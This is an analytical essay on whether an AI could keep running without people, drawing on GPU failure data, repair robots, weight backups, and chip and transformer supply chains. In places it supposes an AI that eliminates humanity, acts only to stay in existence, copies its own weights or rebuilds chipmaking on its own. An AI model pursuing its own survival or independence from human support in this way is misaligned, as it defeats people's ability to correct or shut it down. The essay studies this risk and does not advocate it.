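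Some of these failures were not independent. A single bug in the solid-state disks' built-in software caused a growing number of disk failures, and seven servers produced all 37 interruptions from numerical errors. The bug is a common-cause failure, so keeping more spare disks of the same type would not protect against it.

For a larger job on 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues give a rate of one failure every 18 minutes. This is more than their rate for the smaller job implies, since 12,500 eight-GPU servers at 2.3 failures per 1,000 per day would fail about every 50 minutes. Each restart took about 10 minutes, which would leave only 8 of every 18 minutes for training. They divided the job into groups of thousands of GPUs that could each continue without the others, so a failure restarted only the group it occurred in. The GPUs were as likely to fail as before, but the stall fell to 3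 minutes and the share of time spent on useful training rose from 44 to 80 per cent.

Other clusters have failed more often. *TrainMover* (2024) cites Meta's figure of 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 GPUs. That is about 1.1 failures per GPU per year, or six times the Llama 3 rate. The 480-GPU run with trouble almost every week is closer to Llama 3. At the Llama 3 rate, a job of that size would have about 1.6 interruptions a week. The differences probably reflect the age of the machines, the load on them and what each organisation counts as a failure.

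Cui and colleagues counted 63,253 GPU errors on Delta, but 38,905 of them were memory errors of one type, and a single GPU produced 99 per cent of those. That GPU once kept producing errors for 17 days because nobody was monitoring for them and no one reset it. The team puts the availability of a GPU server at 99.5 per cent, or about 7 minutes of downtime a day. It estimates that a large job would need 5 to 20 per cent extra servers to cover failures.

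Many problems in a data centre are not caused by worn or broken parts. Wan and colleagues list about 55,000 incidents from 778,135 training jobs over three months. More than 17 per cent were deliberate restarts so that engineers could change the code or data, and another quarter came from overloaded processors, too little memory or full disks. Only 311 were plainly labelled as GPU memory errors, missing GPUs or disk faults. The largest group, at 36 per cent, was errors in CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on GPUs. These errors can come from bad hardware or bad code. An AI that ran its own data centre would have to be good at debugging as well as replacing parts.

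### How long a GPU lasts

Hardware also wears out, and interruption rates do not measure how long it lasts. Jeffrey Heninger, writing for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, estimates that a GPU lasts about five to seven years. He uses the figure to argue that an AI that killed everyone would soon lose the hardware it runs on.

The failure data don't show whether he is right. If every interruption that Meta blamed on a faulty GPU or its main memory had destroyed the GPU, the 220 interruptions in 2,424 GPU-years would mean a loss of about 9 per cent a year. At a constant rate, the share of GPUs still working after t years is e^(−0.09t), which gives 64 per cent after five years and 53 per cent after seven. Many of those GPUs surely went back to work after a reset, so the real losses would have been smaller. On these numbers, it would take far longer than seven years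 for all the chips to die.

This calculation's weak point is that it assumes a constant failure rate. Electronics tend to fail often when new, less often for some years, and then more often again as they wear out. The *Salamandra Technical Report* notes that a brand-new cluster is more likely to contain faulty GPUs, and on Delta most of the serious memory faults appeared during the testing phase. Meta's record covers 54 days and Delta's less than two and a half years, so neither can show how often GPUs fail in their sixth year. Delta did record 31 cases of GPUs dropping off their server's internal connection, a fault often caused by repeated heating and cooling, which loosens connections. People's death rates double about every eight years, but nobody has published a comparable curve for the GPUs in today's AI clusters.

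Operators also replace hardware that still works. Large cloud companies generally write off their servers over about five or six years, which is close to Heninger's range, and some investors argue that two or three years is more realistic for AI chips. These periods describe how long a chip is worth the electricity and space it uses. When a new GPU does several times as much work per watt, a company with a limited power supply has good reason to scrap the old one. Some GPUs remain useful for more than seven years. Cloud companies were still renting out Nvidia's V100 chip in 2025, though it went on sale in 2017.

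An AI that cared only about staying in existence could ignore the accounts and keep the old chips. A commenter on Heninger's post complained that it overlooks obvious partial solutions. To make its hardware last longer, the AI could run fewer chips, take parts from dead servers, or keep everything cooler. According to guidance cited in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Tropical Air Free-Cooled Data Center Control*, servers fail 1.61 times as often at 37.5°C as at 20°C. These measures could make a stock of GPUs last well past seven years, but the stock would still shrink. Fans, power supplies and backup batteries wear out too, and any one of them can stop a server whose GPUs still work.

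### Robots in the server hall

Mark Neyer, who had worked on data centre reliability at Google, wrote in 2022 that getting a robot to reseat optical cables reliably is "really, really hard". By 2024, Hong and colleagues at Microsoft had built a prototype that could do part of this job. A small arm with a camera finds its way through the cables, grips a transceiver without pressing on the fibre, and unplugs or reseats it. A second robot separates the transceiver from its cable, then inspects and cleans both. The process takes a few minutes, and the robot checks the eight fibres of a cable end in under 30 seconds, faster than a well-trained person. If it cannot clean the part, it calls for human help.

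Hong and colleagues found the variety of parts and the density of the cabling hardest to deal with, and they had not tried to automate laying new cables. They rate automation from 0, where technicians do everything, to 4, where robots carry out every repair without supervision. They placed their own research between levels 2 and 3, where robots perform particular tasks while people supervise, and they called a fully self-maintaining data centre "many years away".

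Meta has since begun trials in working data centres. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) lists robots from three manufacturers that swap network cables, restart servers, reseat parts and cut off power. The cabling robots have been at Meta's campus in Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025. According to tbreak, a technology site, they are still slower than technicians, have trouble with cables on the floor and may need time to recharge. People have to open doors for them and guide them between buildings. A separate inspection robot's camera cannot tell a red warning light from a green one. Techstrong IT adds that Meta considers robots unsuitable, for now, for the dense cabling of Nvidia's GB300 systems, which are used to run large AI models.

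TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* reports that robots could replace up to 80 per cent of the human workload. This figure is one worker's guess about what would happen if the cable-swapping robots succeeded, and Meta has not measured it. The other three articles all draw on a single WIRED report, so their agreement adds little evidence.

ServerNews' *Машины, которые делают машины* ("Machines that make machines") reported in October 2026 that Nvidia and the manufacturer Foxconn had trained robots to assemble test units for GB300 systems. In factory trials, the robots plugged in connectors with a success rate of 90 to 95 per cent and took about 40 seconds per cable, against a target of 72 seconds for all four cables. If the success rate applies to each cable separately, a robot would get all four right only 66 to 81 per cent of the time. Nvidia says the technology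 is not ready for mass use. A factory is also an easier place to work than a server hall, because the parts arrive clean and in a known position, with no live cables in the way.

The robots that data centres already buy in some numbers mostly patrol. *Data centers are turning to $200,000 robot dogs to guard the facilities* (Jacobs, Fortune, 2026) reports strong demand from AI firms for four-legged robots. One model, Boston Dynamics' Spot, costs between $175,000 and $300,000. At one site in Utah, the robots look for overheating equipment and alert the technicians, who have to fix it.

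Repair robots also break down, so a data centre without people would need robots that could repair one another. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) proposes such a system for data centres in space, where sending a technician is hardly practical. Fixed arms would repair mobile robots, mobile robots would bring parts to the arms, and people would step in only when everything else had failed. If each of four robots is available 95 per cent of the time and any two can handle an emergency, enough robots are available 99.95 per cent of the time. The paper describes this figure as optimistic, because all four could share the same faulty software, power supply or rails.

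Neyer suggested a stricter test. He imagined a sealed data centre whose machines repair everything inside it and take in only discarded electronics, and he thought people should treat the arrival of such a data centre as a serious warning. Even the orbital design falls well short of this test, since it relies on visiting spacecraft to bring replacement robots.

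## Copies and backups: when an AI is actually lost

A data centre that nobody repairs will eventually stop working, but the models it runs can survive in other buildings because a computer can copy a file of weights exactly. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard disk and takes about 11 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second link. If the original and the copy have the same checksum, a short number calculated from the whole file, they are almost certainly identical. A server on another continent can then load the copy and answer questions just as the original server would have.

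Nobody can back up a person. Memories and character depend on the fine structure of a living brain, and no machine can record that structure in full or rebuild it in another body.

### Four kinds of loss

The smallest loss is the end of an instance, because another can soon start from the same weights. But the new instance may not know what the old one was doing. During a conversation or a long task, a model keeps the text so far and its intermediate results in the GPU's memory, which loses its contents when the power fails. In most current systems the weights don't change during use, so they hold no trace of the task either. Only what the software had saved to disk survives, such as a log of the conversation or a file of notes. An AI that had spent three weeks on a plan without saving anything would restart with the same abilities but would have to begin the plan again.

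Losing every copy of the weights is far more serious, and of the four losses it comes closest to a death, because the abilities are lost too. If the training data, code and chips survive, people can train a model again, but for the largest models that takes thousands of GPUs and weeks or months of work. The new model would be similar to the old one but not identical, since training starts from random numbers and small differences grow along the way.

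Finally, the weights might survive after all the hardware able to run them has gone. How much hardware that includes depends on how fast the model has to run. The full model needs two servers with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs each, because its weights take up 810 gigabytes and one such server has only 640 gigabytes of GPU memory. Rounding each weight to one byte halves the file, so it fits on one server, usually with a small loss of quality. A computer without a GPU can also run the model if it has enough ordinary memory, but very slowly. Almost every large computer would have to disappear before the model became completely unusable, although a model that takes a minute to write each sentence would probably be too slow to manage a power station. Building a suitable machine would make the model usable again, which would not be possible if the weights were lost.

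### How much protection copies give

Suppose a company keeps n copies of a model's weights, and each copy has a probability q of failing within a year. If the failures are independent, the probability that all the copies fail is

P = q^n

If each of five copies has a 10 per cent chance of being lost, and the losses are independent, the chance of losing all five is 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. A sixth copy would lower it to 1 in a million.

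Now suppose there is also a 1 per cent chance each year of a common-cause failure that destroys all the copies at once. If c stands for that chance, the total becomes

P = c + (1 − c) × q^n = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.01001

That is about 1 per cent, a thousand times the earlier figure. With ten copies instead of five, the total is still about 1 per cent, because almost all of the risk comes from the shared event. To reduce that risk, the company has to keep the copies in places and under arrangements that are unlikely to fail together.

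The calculation covers a single year. Over decades, backups protect an AI well only if someone keeps replacing the copies that fail. Leaving aside the common cause, the chance of losing all five copies within 20 years is about 1 in 5,000 if someone restores the full set every year. If nobody does, each copy has a 0.9^20, or 12 per cent, chance of lasting that long, and the chance of losing all five is (1 − 0.9^20)^5, or about 52 per cent.

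### A fire, a war and a software bug

On 26 September 2025, routine maintenance caused a fire that destroyed the servers at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon. Contractors were replacing batteries in the backup power supply, which was meant to protect the servers. The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026) reports that government auditors found the job had been passed down to two unlicensed firms, whose workers did not switch off the power to the battery rack.

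The fire halted 647 government systems. According to BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services*, it destroyed 96, and operators shut down the other 551 to prevent heat damage. All the destroyed systems had backup data except G-Drive, an online store for civil servants' files, which an official said was too large to back up. It held 858 terabytes, about a thousand times as much as the weights of the largest Llama 3 model. Asia Business Daily's *"We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost* reports that 125,000 people actually used it and that one ministry had kept all its work there. Officials believed that final reports had survived, because staff also filed those in a separate system.

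Where backups existed, they saved the data but did not restore services quickly. None of the 96 systems had standby servers ready to take over, according to Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters*. Six days after the fire, only 110 of the 647 systems were running, and full recovery took 95 days. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't targets one-hour recovery for key information systems* reports that the government now plans to run its 76 most important systems at two separate centres so that it can restore them within an hour of a disaster.

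Several buildings can also fail together. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, divides each of its regions into availability zones, separate data centres that back one another up. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* says this design is meant for local failures such as a fire or a power cut. In March 2026, Iranian drone strikes disabled two of the three zones in the United Arab Emirates at once and damaged another site in Bahrain. A second Bahraini zone failed in April, which took the whole Bahrain region offline.

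On 15 September, AWS acknowledged that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirati zones. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that most customers had already relocated, using backups where they had them. Customers with a copy in every Bahraini zone but none elsewhere lost as much as those with a single copy there. One more copy on another continent would have protected their data better than any number of copies in Bahrain.

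A single fault can also stop many healthy machines without damaging them. In October 2025, a fault disrupted AWS services in northern Virginia for about 14 and a half hours, according to the times in AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025). InfoQ (2025) traces it to a hidden bug in the automated system that manages network addresses for DynamoDB, an AWS database. Programs could no longer find the database, so services that relied on it also failed, including the one that starts new servers. An outage like this could prevent a model from restarting even if every copy of its weights were intact.

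Copies of an AI's weights kept in different buildings or regions may still have the same owner. A company can order its staff to delete every copy, or it can lose the key that decrypts them. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, but such a promise offers little protection if the company fails. Developers of closed models also have a reason to keep few copies, because each additional copy gives thieves another chance to steal the weights. Models with published weights, such as Llama 3, are much harder to lose, because many people and organisations have downloaded them and no single order could get every copy deleted.

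People make nearly all of these copies, although an AI that wanted to survive would have a reason to make its own. The UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* describes 2025 tests in which models improved at several of the skills needed for self-replication, but only in controlled, simplified environments. The Institute cautioned that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean a model could replicate itself successfully.

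### How long stored weights last

All the copies of a model, wherever they are, depend on people for electricity and repair. The loss of human support that the dependence claim describes would therefore be a common-cause failure for running systems everywhere. It would not erase the files at once, though. How long they stayed readable would depend on what they were stored on. These figures are rough, and heat or damp shortens most of them:

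| Medium | Typical life on a shelf, without power | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Solid-state disk | A year or so if heavily worn, several years if nearly new | The electric charge that stores the data leaks away |
| Hard disk | Five to ten years, sometimes much longer | Moving parts seize up, and the magnetism slowly weakens |
| Magnetic tape | Up to about 30 years in a cool, dry room | The tape deteriorates, and drives that can read it become rare |
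| Recordable optical disc | A few years to a century, depending on the type | The recording layer fades or corrodes |
| Laser-written glass | Thousands of years, by laboratory estimates | Hardly any machines can read it |

Disks in a working data centre last about as long as those on a shelf. Roughly 1 or 2 per cent of hard disks fail in a year of use, and operators replace most of the rest after about five years. Archives keep data for longer than that by copying it to new media before the old media fail and checking each copy against its checksum. Storage systems correct many small errors, and a few slightly wrong numbers among 405 billion weights would usually make no noticeable difference.

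Tape could therefore preserve a model for decades after the GPUs that once ran it had failed. Running it again would require a drive that can read the tape, a computer with enough memory, the program that applies the weights to an input, and electricity. A person or a working machine would also have to connect these things and start the program, because a file of weights doesn't contain the machinery to start itself, as a seed does when it gets wet. If an AI eliminated people and then lost its last working computers, nothing would be left to run its weights, even though they might remain readable for another 30 years.

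### Would an AI that can restart be ageless?

In *Synthesizing Methuselah*, Gibson (2023) argues that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he takes to be a conscious machine with abilities comparable to a person's, could be ageless. Its hardware would wear out, but others could replace it or move the software to new machines, which nobody can do with a brain. Only a catastrophic failure of the whole system would endanger an AGI spread across many computers. Gibson does not call it strictly immortal, because an accident or an attack could still destroy it.

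Actuaries would describe an ageless being as one whose death rate does not rise with age. The five well-kept copies fit this description, since their invented risk of about 1 per cent a year would be the same in the hundredth year as in the first. By the Gompertz figures for American men, a man reaches that death rate at about 60, and it keeps rising after that. Although ageless, the model would have only an even chance of lasting 69 years, since 0.99^69 is about a half.

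In practice the risk might not stay constant, because the things the file depends on change even though the file does not age. New chips may not run old software, an owner may see no reason to keep paying for a model once newer ones are better, and the people who knew how to operate it leave. Each of these problems has a remedy, but someone has to apply it.

Gibson argues that if an AGI mattered morally as much as a person, people would owe it electricity, software updates and repairs, much as they owe food to someone who is starving. Unlike the duty to feed a person, which ends when the person dies, a duty to an ageless machine might never end, and a growing population of such machines would need more and more cobalt, silicon and electricity. One way to avoid this would be to build in a date at which the AGI shuts down permanently. Gibson concludes that prudence favours doing so, but is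 not a sufficient reason to impose such a harm on a being with moral worth.

An AI that goes without electricity for three months can resume where it stopped, provided its weights and memory are on a disk, whereas a person who goes without food for that long dies. Keeping the AI in storage would cost very little. Five copies of an 810-gigabyte model need five disks, and if each disk lasts about five years, the yearly upkeep is one new disk and an hour or so of copying.

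Keeping an AI running takes far more than storing a copy of it. Two servers with eight GPUs each, at up to 700 watts per GPU, draw about 11 kilowatts before cooling, as much as 110 human bodies. How much upkeep others might owe an ageless AI therefore depends partly on whether a long pause would harm it, which is a moral question that engineering cannot settle. If it has to keep running, it will also wear out one set of chips after another, and the replacements have to be delivered physically.

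## The supply chain for replacement chips and power equipment

Making a replacement for a worn-out AI chip can take more than 1,000 process steps and as many as 500 specialised chemicals, according to OECD figures cited in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). No single company or country carries out all of the steps.

### From quartz to a working server

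The silicon in a chip comes from quartz. A furnace uses carbon to strip out the oxygen, leaving silicon that is about 98 per cent pure. A chemical plant turns this silicon into a gas, distils out the impurities, and deposits the silicon again as a solid called polysilicon. Polysilicon for chips can contain no more than about one part of impurity in a hundred billion. Solar panels, which can use less pure grades, take 97.6 per cent of the world's polysilicon. According to the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the trade body of American chipmakers, producers of the purest grade need the solar business to keep their plants busy.

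The polysilicon then has to become a single crystal. A crystal grower melts it in a crucible at more than 1,400°C, dips a small seed crystal into the melt, and slowly pulls the seed upwards while turning it. Silicon solidifies on the seed and forms an ingot about two metres long, weighing about 270 kilograms. Saws slice the ingot into thin discs called wafers, and other machines grind and polish them.

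The crucible is also quartz. It can be used only once, and it has to be extremely pure because impurities would leak into the melt. The American Ceramic Society estimates that 70 to 90 per cent of the quartz for these crucibles comes from Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina, and warns that advanced chip production would halt within months if shipments from the town stopped. CRU's *How has HPQ demand and supply emerged as a hot topic* names only two companies that can make the premium grade economically and at scale, and both operate there.

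In September 2024, Hurricane Helene damaged roads, homes and power lines in the area and cut off access to the mines, according to TechInsights' *Hurricane Helene Disrupts Access to the World’s most Critical Quartz Mine*. Project Blue's *Sibelco rushes to re-establish HPQ production* reported that four large chipmakers, including TSMC and Samsung, expected no significant disruption because they had enough stock. Production resumed within weeks, too soon to test the warning about a longer stoppage.

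There are other sources of quartz. In April 2025, China announced reserves of more than 35 million tonnes that reached 99.995 to 99.998 per cent purity in early tests. Spruce Pine's quartz is more than 99.999 per cent pure, so the Chinese quartz has at least two to five times as many impurities. Goodin (2026) writes in *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)*, a summary for the US Geological Survey, that factory-grown quartz could replace natural quartz but that its price deters buyers. By his figures, it costs about $200 a kilogram, compared with at most $12 for natural quartz. A chipmaker with no alternative could probably afford this, because the crucible accounts for very little of a chip's cost.

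According to Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of how few suppliers the industry has, a 1 per cent rise in an input's price raises a product's cost by θ per cent, where θ is the input's share of that cost. Doubling the price of an input that makes up a thousandth of the cost adds only about 0.1 per cent. But production stops if the input becomes unavailable, however small its share.

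In the chip factory, or fab, machines build the circuit on the wafer in layers. One machine coats the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive film, and another projects a pattern of light onto the film. A chemical washes away part of the film, and other machines etch the bare areas or add material to them. An advanced chip goes through this cycle dozens of times over about three months. Its finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. A laser produces this light by flattening tiny droplets of molten tin and then turning them into a glowing plasma.

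Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. It has 5,100 suppliers, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. Some of them are as hard to replace as ASML itself. heise online's *Lithography systems* reports that ASML can raise its output only gradually, partly because it depends on firms such as Zeiss and Trumpf. Zeiss is the sole supplier of the optics, according to longform.social's summary of ASML's report.

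The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and supply it with data. In a step called advanced packaging, a factory mounts the processor and the stacks on a shared base whose fine wiring connects them. Electronics manufacturers then put this package on a circuit board and build the boards into servers with power supplies, network cards and cooling parts, which have their own supply chains.

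The table shows the main suppliers at each step. Most of the shares come from Akimitsu. The quartz share comes from the American Ceramic Society and the polysilicon share from the Semiconductor Industry Association. The memory shares are Counterpoint Research's figures for the second quarter of 2026, as reported by SamMobile (2026).

| Step | Main suppliers | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Quartz for crucibles | Sibelco, The Quartz Corp | 70–90% from one town |
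| Chip-grade polysilicon | Wacker (Germany), Hemlock (US) | About three quarters from these two |
| Wafers | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO, GlobalWafers, SK Siltron, Siltronic | About 90% from five firms |
| EUV machines | ASML | 100% |
| Making the most advanced processors | TSMC | 92% in Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 50%, 33% and the remainder |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | About 90% |
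| Design of AI chips | Nvidia | About 86% |

Some of these figures are doubtful. The Taiwan figure comes from a 2021 report, and TSMC has since started making advanced chips in Arizona. Siltronic's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) says the five largest wafer makers meet about 75 per cent of world demand, while the Semiconductor Industry Association gives the six largest 92 per cent. These figures can't both describe the same market, because the sixth-largest maker would then have about 17 per cent of it, more than the five larger makers' average of about 15 per cent.

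Nvidia's market share matters less for upkeep than for business. A chip design is a set of files, so anyone who has the files can reuse them without Nvidia.

Some of the raw materials come from even fewer places. China produces about 99 per cent of the world's raw gallium, a metal used in power electronics and in the lasers of optical links. In 2024 it banned gallium exports to the United States, but it later suspended the ban. Akimitsu points out that gallium isn't geologically scarce. Aluminium ore contains traces of it, and other countries could recover it if they built the plants.

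### Transformers

New chips need electricity, and the grid relies on large transformers to raise the voltage for long-distance transmission and lower it at the other end. The technology is old, but a large transformer can weigh several hundred tonnes, with copper coils around a core of thin sheets of special steel, in a tank of oil. Workers wind much of the coil by hand and dry it thoroughly before they fill the tank. Manufacturers build most large units to order for one site, so a spare from another site may not fit.

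The leading makers of large transformers include Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy, GE Vernova, HD Hyundai Electric and China's TBEA. None of them dominates the market the way ASML dominates its own. The special steel used in transformers comes from fewer companies, and only one makes it in the United States. Buyers in America and Europe have recently waited roughly two to four years for a large transformer, compared with about a year before 2021. Most of that is time in the queue, since the work itself takes months. Buyers also wait several years for large gas turbines, which come mainly from three manufacturers.

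A transformer typically lasts about 40 years, so a grid has to replace only about one in 40 each year. Losing many at once would be much worse because factories have little spare capacity. New power stations are delayed for a different reason, the wait for a grid connection. Akimitsu notes that this wait is typically about five years in the United States, but part of it is for approval, which an AI with no regulators to satisfy could skip.

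### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts argues that much of the knowledge behind chipmaking is "local and illegible". Engineers carry it in their heads and pass it on through apprenticeship and experience, and other organisations have found it hard to copy. Crystal growing, for example, is as much an art as a science, according to the American Ceramic Society, and growers learn it from a master over a long time. China has 94.7 per cent of the world's polysilicon capacity, nearly all of it for solar panels, but the Semiconductor Industry Association says Chinese producers still lack the equipment and know-how to make chip-grade polysilicon at scale.

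In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee talks with Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Lee imagines that everyone who works in the chip industry disappears but leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings keep a certain machine from causing a certain fault.

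Cotra replies that automating this work would be profitable, so companies may already have trained AI systems to do it by the time the question arises. Cotra adds that an AI might learn well enough to start from the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee accepts that an AI system somewhere might have the missing knowledge by then. Both Lee's estimate of "decades" and Cotra's expectations of future AI are guesses.

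TSMC postponed production at its first Arizona fab from 2024 to 2025 because it could not find enough workers with the skills to install the equipment. It sent experienced technicians from Taiwan. Production began at the end of 2024 after all, and the company said the share of working chips was about the same as in Taiwan. Siltronic uses standard processes and largely identical machines at its wafer plants so that it can transfer knowledge between them.

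New companies can learn too. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* shows that the Chinese firm CXMT had 10 per cent of the market for DRAM, the main type of computer memory, in the second quarter of 2026, up from 4 per cent a year earlier. CXMT was founded in 2016 and started with technical files from a bankrupt German manufacturer, and it also hired experienced engineers. In all these cases, people who already knew the work could teach it. The cases suggest that know-how can move within a few years when the people who have it move, but they don't show how long it would take to recover that know-how without them.

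Thousands of process steps in a fab interact in ways that engineers do not fully understand. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* argues that even a perfect analyst would have to run real wafers to find out where the defects come from. It forecasts that human-level AI in humanoid robots would speed up the growth of chipmaking by only 20 to 30 per cent over two or three years. The post presents this as a hypothesis about how fast the industry can expand, not about whether machines could run it.

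### How a longer chain can be safer

If a product needs m inputs, and each is available with probability p independently of the others, the probability that the whole chain works is

P = p^m

With 1,000 inputs, each available 99.9 per cent of the time, P is about 37 per cent, the same as for the machine with 1,000 essential parts. If every input instead has two independent suppliers, either of which could meet the whole demand, the probability that both fail is 0.001², or one in a million. Each input is then available 99.9999 per cent of the time, and the chain works with a probability of about 99.9 per cent. Doubling the number of suppliers makes the chain more complex but far less fragile.

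That result assumes that suppliers fail independently, which the two quartz companies in Spruce Pine do not. Suppose ten of the 1,000 inputs each have both suppliers in one town, where a storm or flood has a 0.1 per cent chance of stopping both. P falls to about 98.9 per cent, and those ten inputs account for about ten times as much risk as the other 990 combined.

Many steps in the real chain effectively have fewer than two suppliers. Akimitsu measures concentration as an equivalent number of equal-sized suppliers, which is one divided by the sum of the squares of the suppliers' market shares. This number is about 2.6 for high-bandwidth memory (with shares of 50, 33 and 17 per cent), about 1.2 for advanced packaging, and exactly 1 for EUV machines. Even 2.6 overstates the safety margin, because Samsung and Micron would have to double their output if SK Hynix stopped, and they could not do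 that quickly.

The formula also leaves out stocks. Chipmakers did not expect the hurricane to hurt them because stocks would last long enough to cover the disruption. But neither stocks nor second suppliers would protect the supply chain for long if all the people who run it were gone.

### A factory that makes itself

To do without human suppliers, an AI would need a production system that supplied all of its own parts, materials, energy and know-how, a property called complete closure. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of such a system in the late 1940s. His self-reproducing machine has a constructor that can build anything from a description, a copier that duplicates descriptions, a controller, and a stored description of all three. The controller has the constructor read the description and build a new constructor, copier and controller. It then has the copier duplicate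 the description and puts the duplicate into the new machine, which can now reproduce itself too.

Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine uses its description twice, once as instructions to follow and once as a text to copy. If it didn't copy the description, its offspring could not reproduce. Cells do something similar with DNA, whose structure nobody knew when von Neumann first presented the idea. He proved that self-reproduction is logically possible but left open where the parts would come from. In his physical version, the machine floats in a store of ready-made parts and only has to pick them out and join them.

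In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group designed a self-replicating factory for the Moon. A seed factory of about 100 tonnes would land there and build a copy of itself in roughly a year. Robots would dig up lunar soil, a chemical plant would separate it into useful elements, workshops would turn these into parts, and other robots would assemble the parts. Solar panels would provide the power. If every factory copied itself each year, there would be 2^10, or 1,024, factories after ten years.

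The group divided closure into matter, energy and information. It thought the factory could make at least 90 per cent of its own mass, while Earth would send the rest as "vitamin" parts, such as microchips and precision bearings, which weigh little but are hard to make. If a factory makes a share c of its own mass, each tonne of imports supports 1/(1 − c) tonnes of new factory, which is 10 tonnes at 90 per cent closure and 100 tonnes at 99 per cent. If deliveries stop, a factory at either level cannot finish a copy, because a robot does not work without its microchip.

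The last few per cent of closure are the hardest because every missing part needs a machine to make it, and that machine has its own parts. An AI chip weighs a few grams, but the EUV machine used to make it weighs well over 100 tonnes and has about 100,000 parts, many of them from specialists whose tools are just as hard to make. Adding an EUV machine to the lunar factory would remove one item from the list of things the factory can't make and add thousands more. Closure improves only when a new machine can make more of the missing parts than it adds to the list.

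Small scale is another difficulty. A small factory might need only a few dozen precision bearings a year, but making them takes much the same equipment as making millions. Producers of chip-grade polysilicon on Earth already face this problem and rely on solar customers to keep their plants busy. An industry that supplied only AI chips would have to do without those customers or build a solar industry too.

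### Could the chip industry be much simpler?

People built today's supply chain to make chips cheaply, but an AI whose only goal was survival might build a different one. In the forum discussion of *Foom & Doom 1*, a post by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes about the sudden arrival of superhuman AI, one participant imagines an AI that has outlived humanity, runs on solar panels and salvaged chips, and has plenty of time. It could pattern new chips with electron-beam machines, which are far easier to build than extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines and have better resolution. Electron-beam machines are very slow, but the AI could fill enormous warehouses with millions of them, which no human business would pay for.

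The other participant first objects that the power grid would fail within days or weeks, but eventually agrees that such an AI could rebuild the supply chain, though slowly and painfully, because it has its own solar panels. Nobody in the exchange checks whether the electron-beam factory would work.

Several companies build machines that draw the pattern directly on the photoresist, point by point. Laboratories have used them for decades, and chipmakers use them to make masks, the master patterns for ordinary lithography. An EUV machine is much harder to simplify, because a weaker laser would not turn the tin into the plasma that emits EUV light.

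Their speed is easy to estimate. The time to expose one layer is

t = D × A / I

where D is the electric charge that the photoresist needs per unit of area, A is the area to be drawn and I is the beam current. Take a charge of 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre, a fine beam of 10 nanoamperes, and a pattern that covers half of a 300-millimetre wafer, or about 350 square centimetres. One layer then takes 3.5 million seconds, or about 41 days. The latest common EUV machine handles 220 wafers an hour, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript* of ASML's results, or one every 16 seconds. That makes it about 200,000 times as fast. A wafer with 70 layers would spend nearly eight years under the electron beam, longer than Heninger expects a GPU to last.

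The AI could avoid most of that delay by using smaller pieces of silicon. A piece holding one large GPU of 8 square centimetres would take about 11 hours per layer, or a little over a month for all 70. To replace a cluster of 16,384 GPUs, like the one that trained Llama 3, every seven years, the AI would need about 2,340 working GPUs a year. If half the GPUs it made worked, it would need about 400 electron-beam machines to pattern them. Their memory chips need several times as much silicon, which might bring the total to two or three thousand machines. These rough estimates leave out breakdowns, but they suggest that an AI with modest needs could manage with far fewer than millions of machines, which weakens the objection that the process is too slow.

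Speeding the machines up is difficult. Electrons repel one another, so a stronger beam spreads out and blurs the pattern, and parallel beams that run too close together push each other off course. Using fewer electrons for each feature saves time but makes the edges randomly uneven. The beam also knocks other electrons loose in the photoresist, and these expose nearby areas. *The future of lithography* notes that these secondary electrons already limit the resolution of EUV, so an electron beam has less of an advantage in practice than its narrow width suggests. The Dutch company Mapper spent years developing a chipmaking machine with thousands of beams and went bankrupt in 2018. Its bankruptcy is stronger evidence that such machines struggle to compete with ordinary lithography on cost than that they are physically impossible.

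The more serious objection is that electron beams would simplify only the patterning. The AI would still have to purify silicon, grow crystals, deposit and etch the layers, and package the chips. By the same chain formula, if each of 1,000 steps ruined 1 per cent of the chips, only about four in 100,000 would survive. For half the chips to work, the average step could ruin no more than about 0.07 per cent.

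Older kinds of chip take fewer steps and less precision to make. In 2021 Sam Zeloof, an American student, made a chip with about 1,200 transistors in his parents' garage, though he used second-hand equipment and materials made by others. Nvidia's GeForce 2, from 2000, had 25 million transistors, and factories produced it without EUV light. The H100, the GPU that trained Llama 3, has 80 billion. Matching that number would take 3,200 of the old chips, and matching the H100's speed would take more, because the old transistors are slower. A simpler chip industry would therefore need far more chips and far more electricity to run the same AI.

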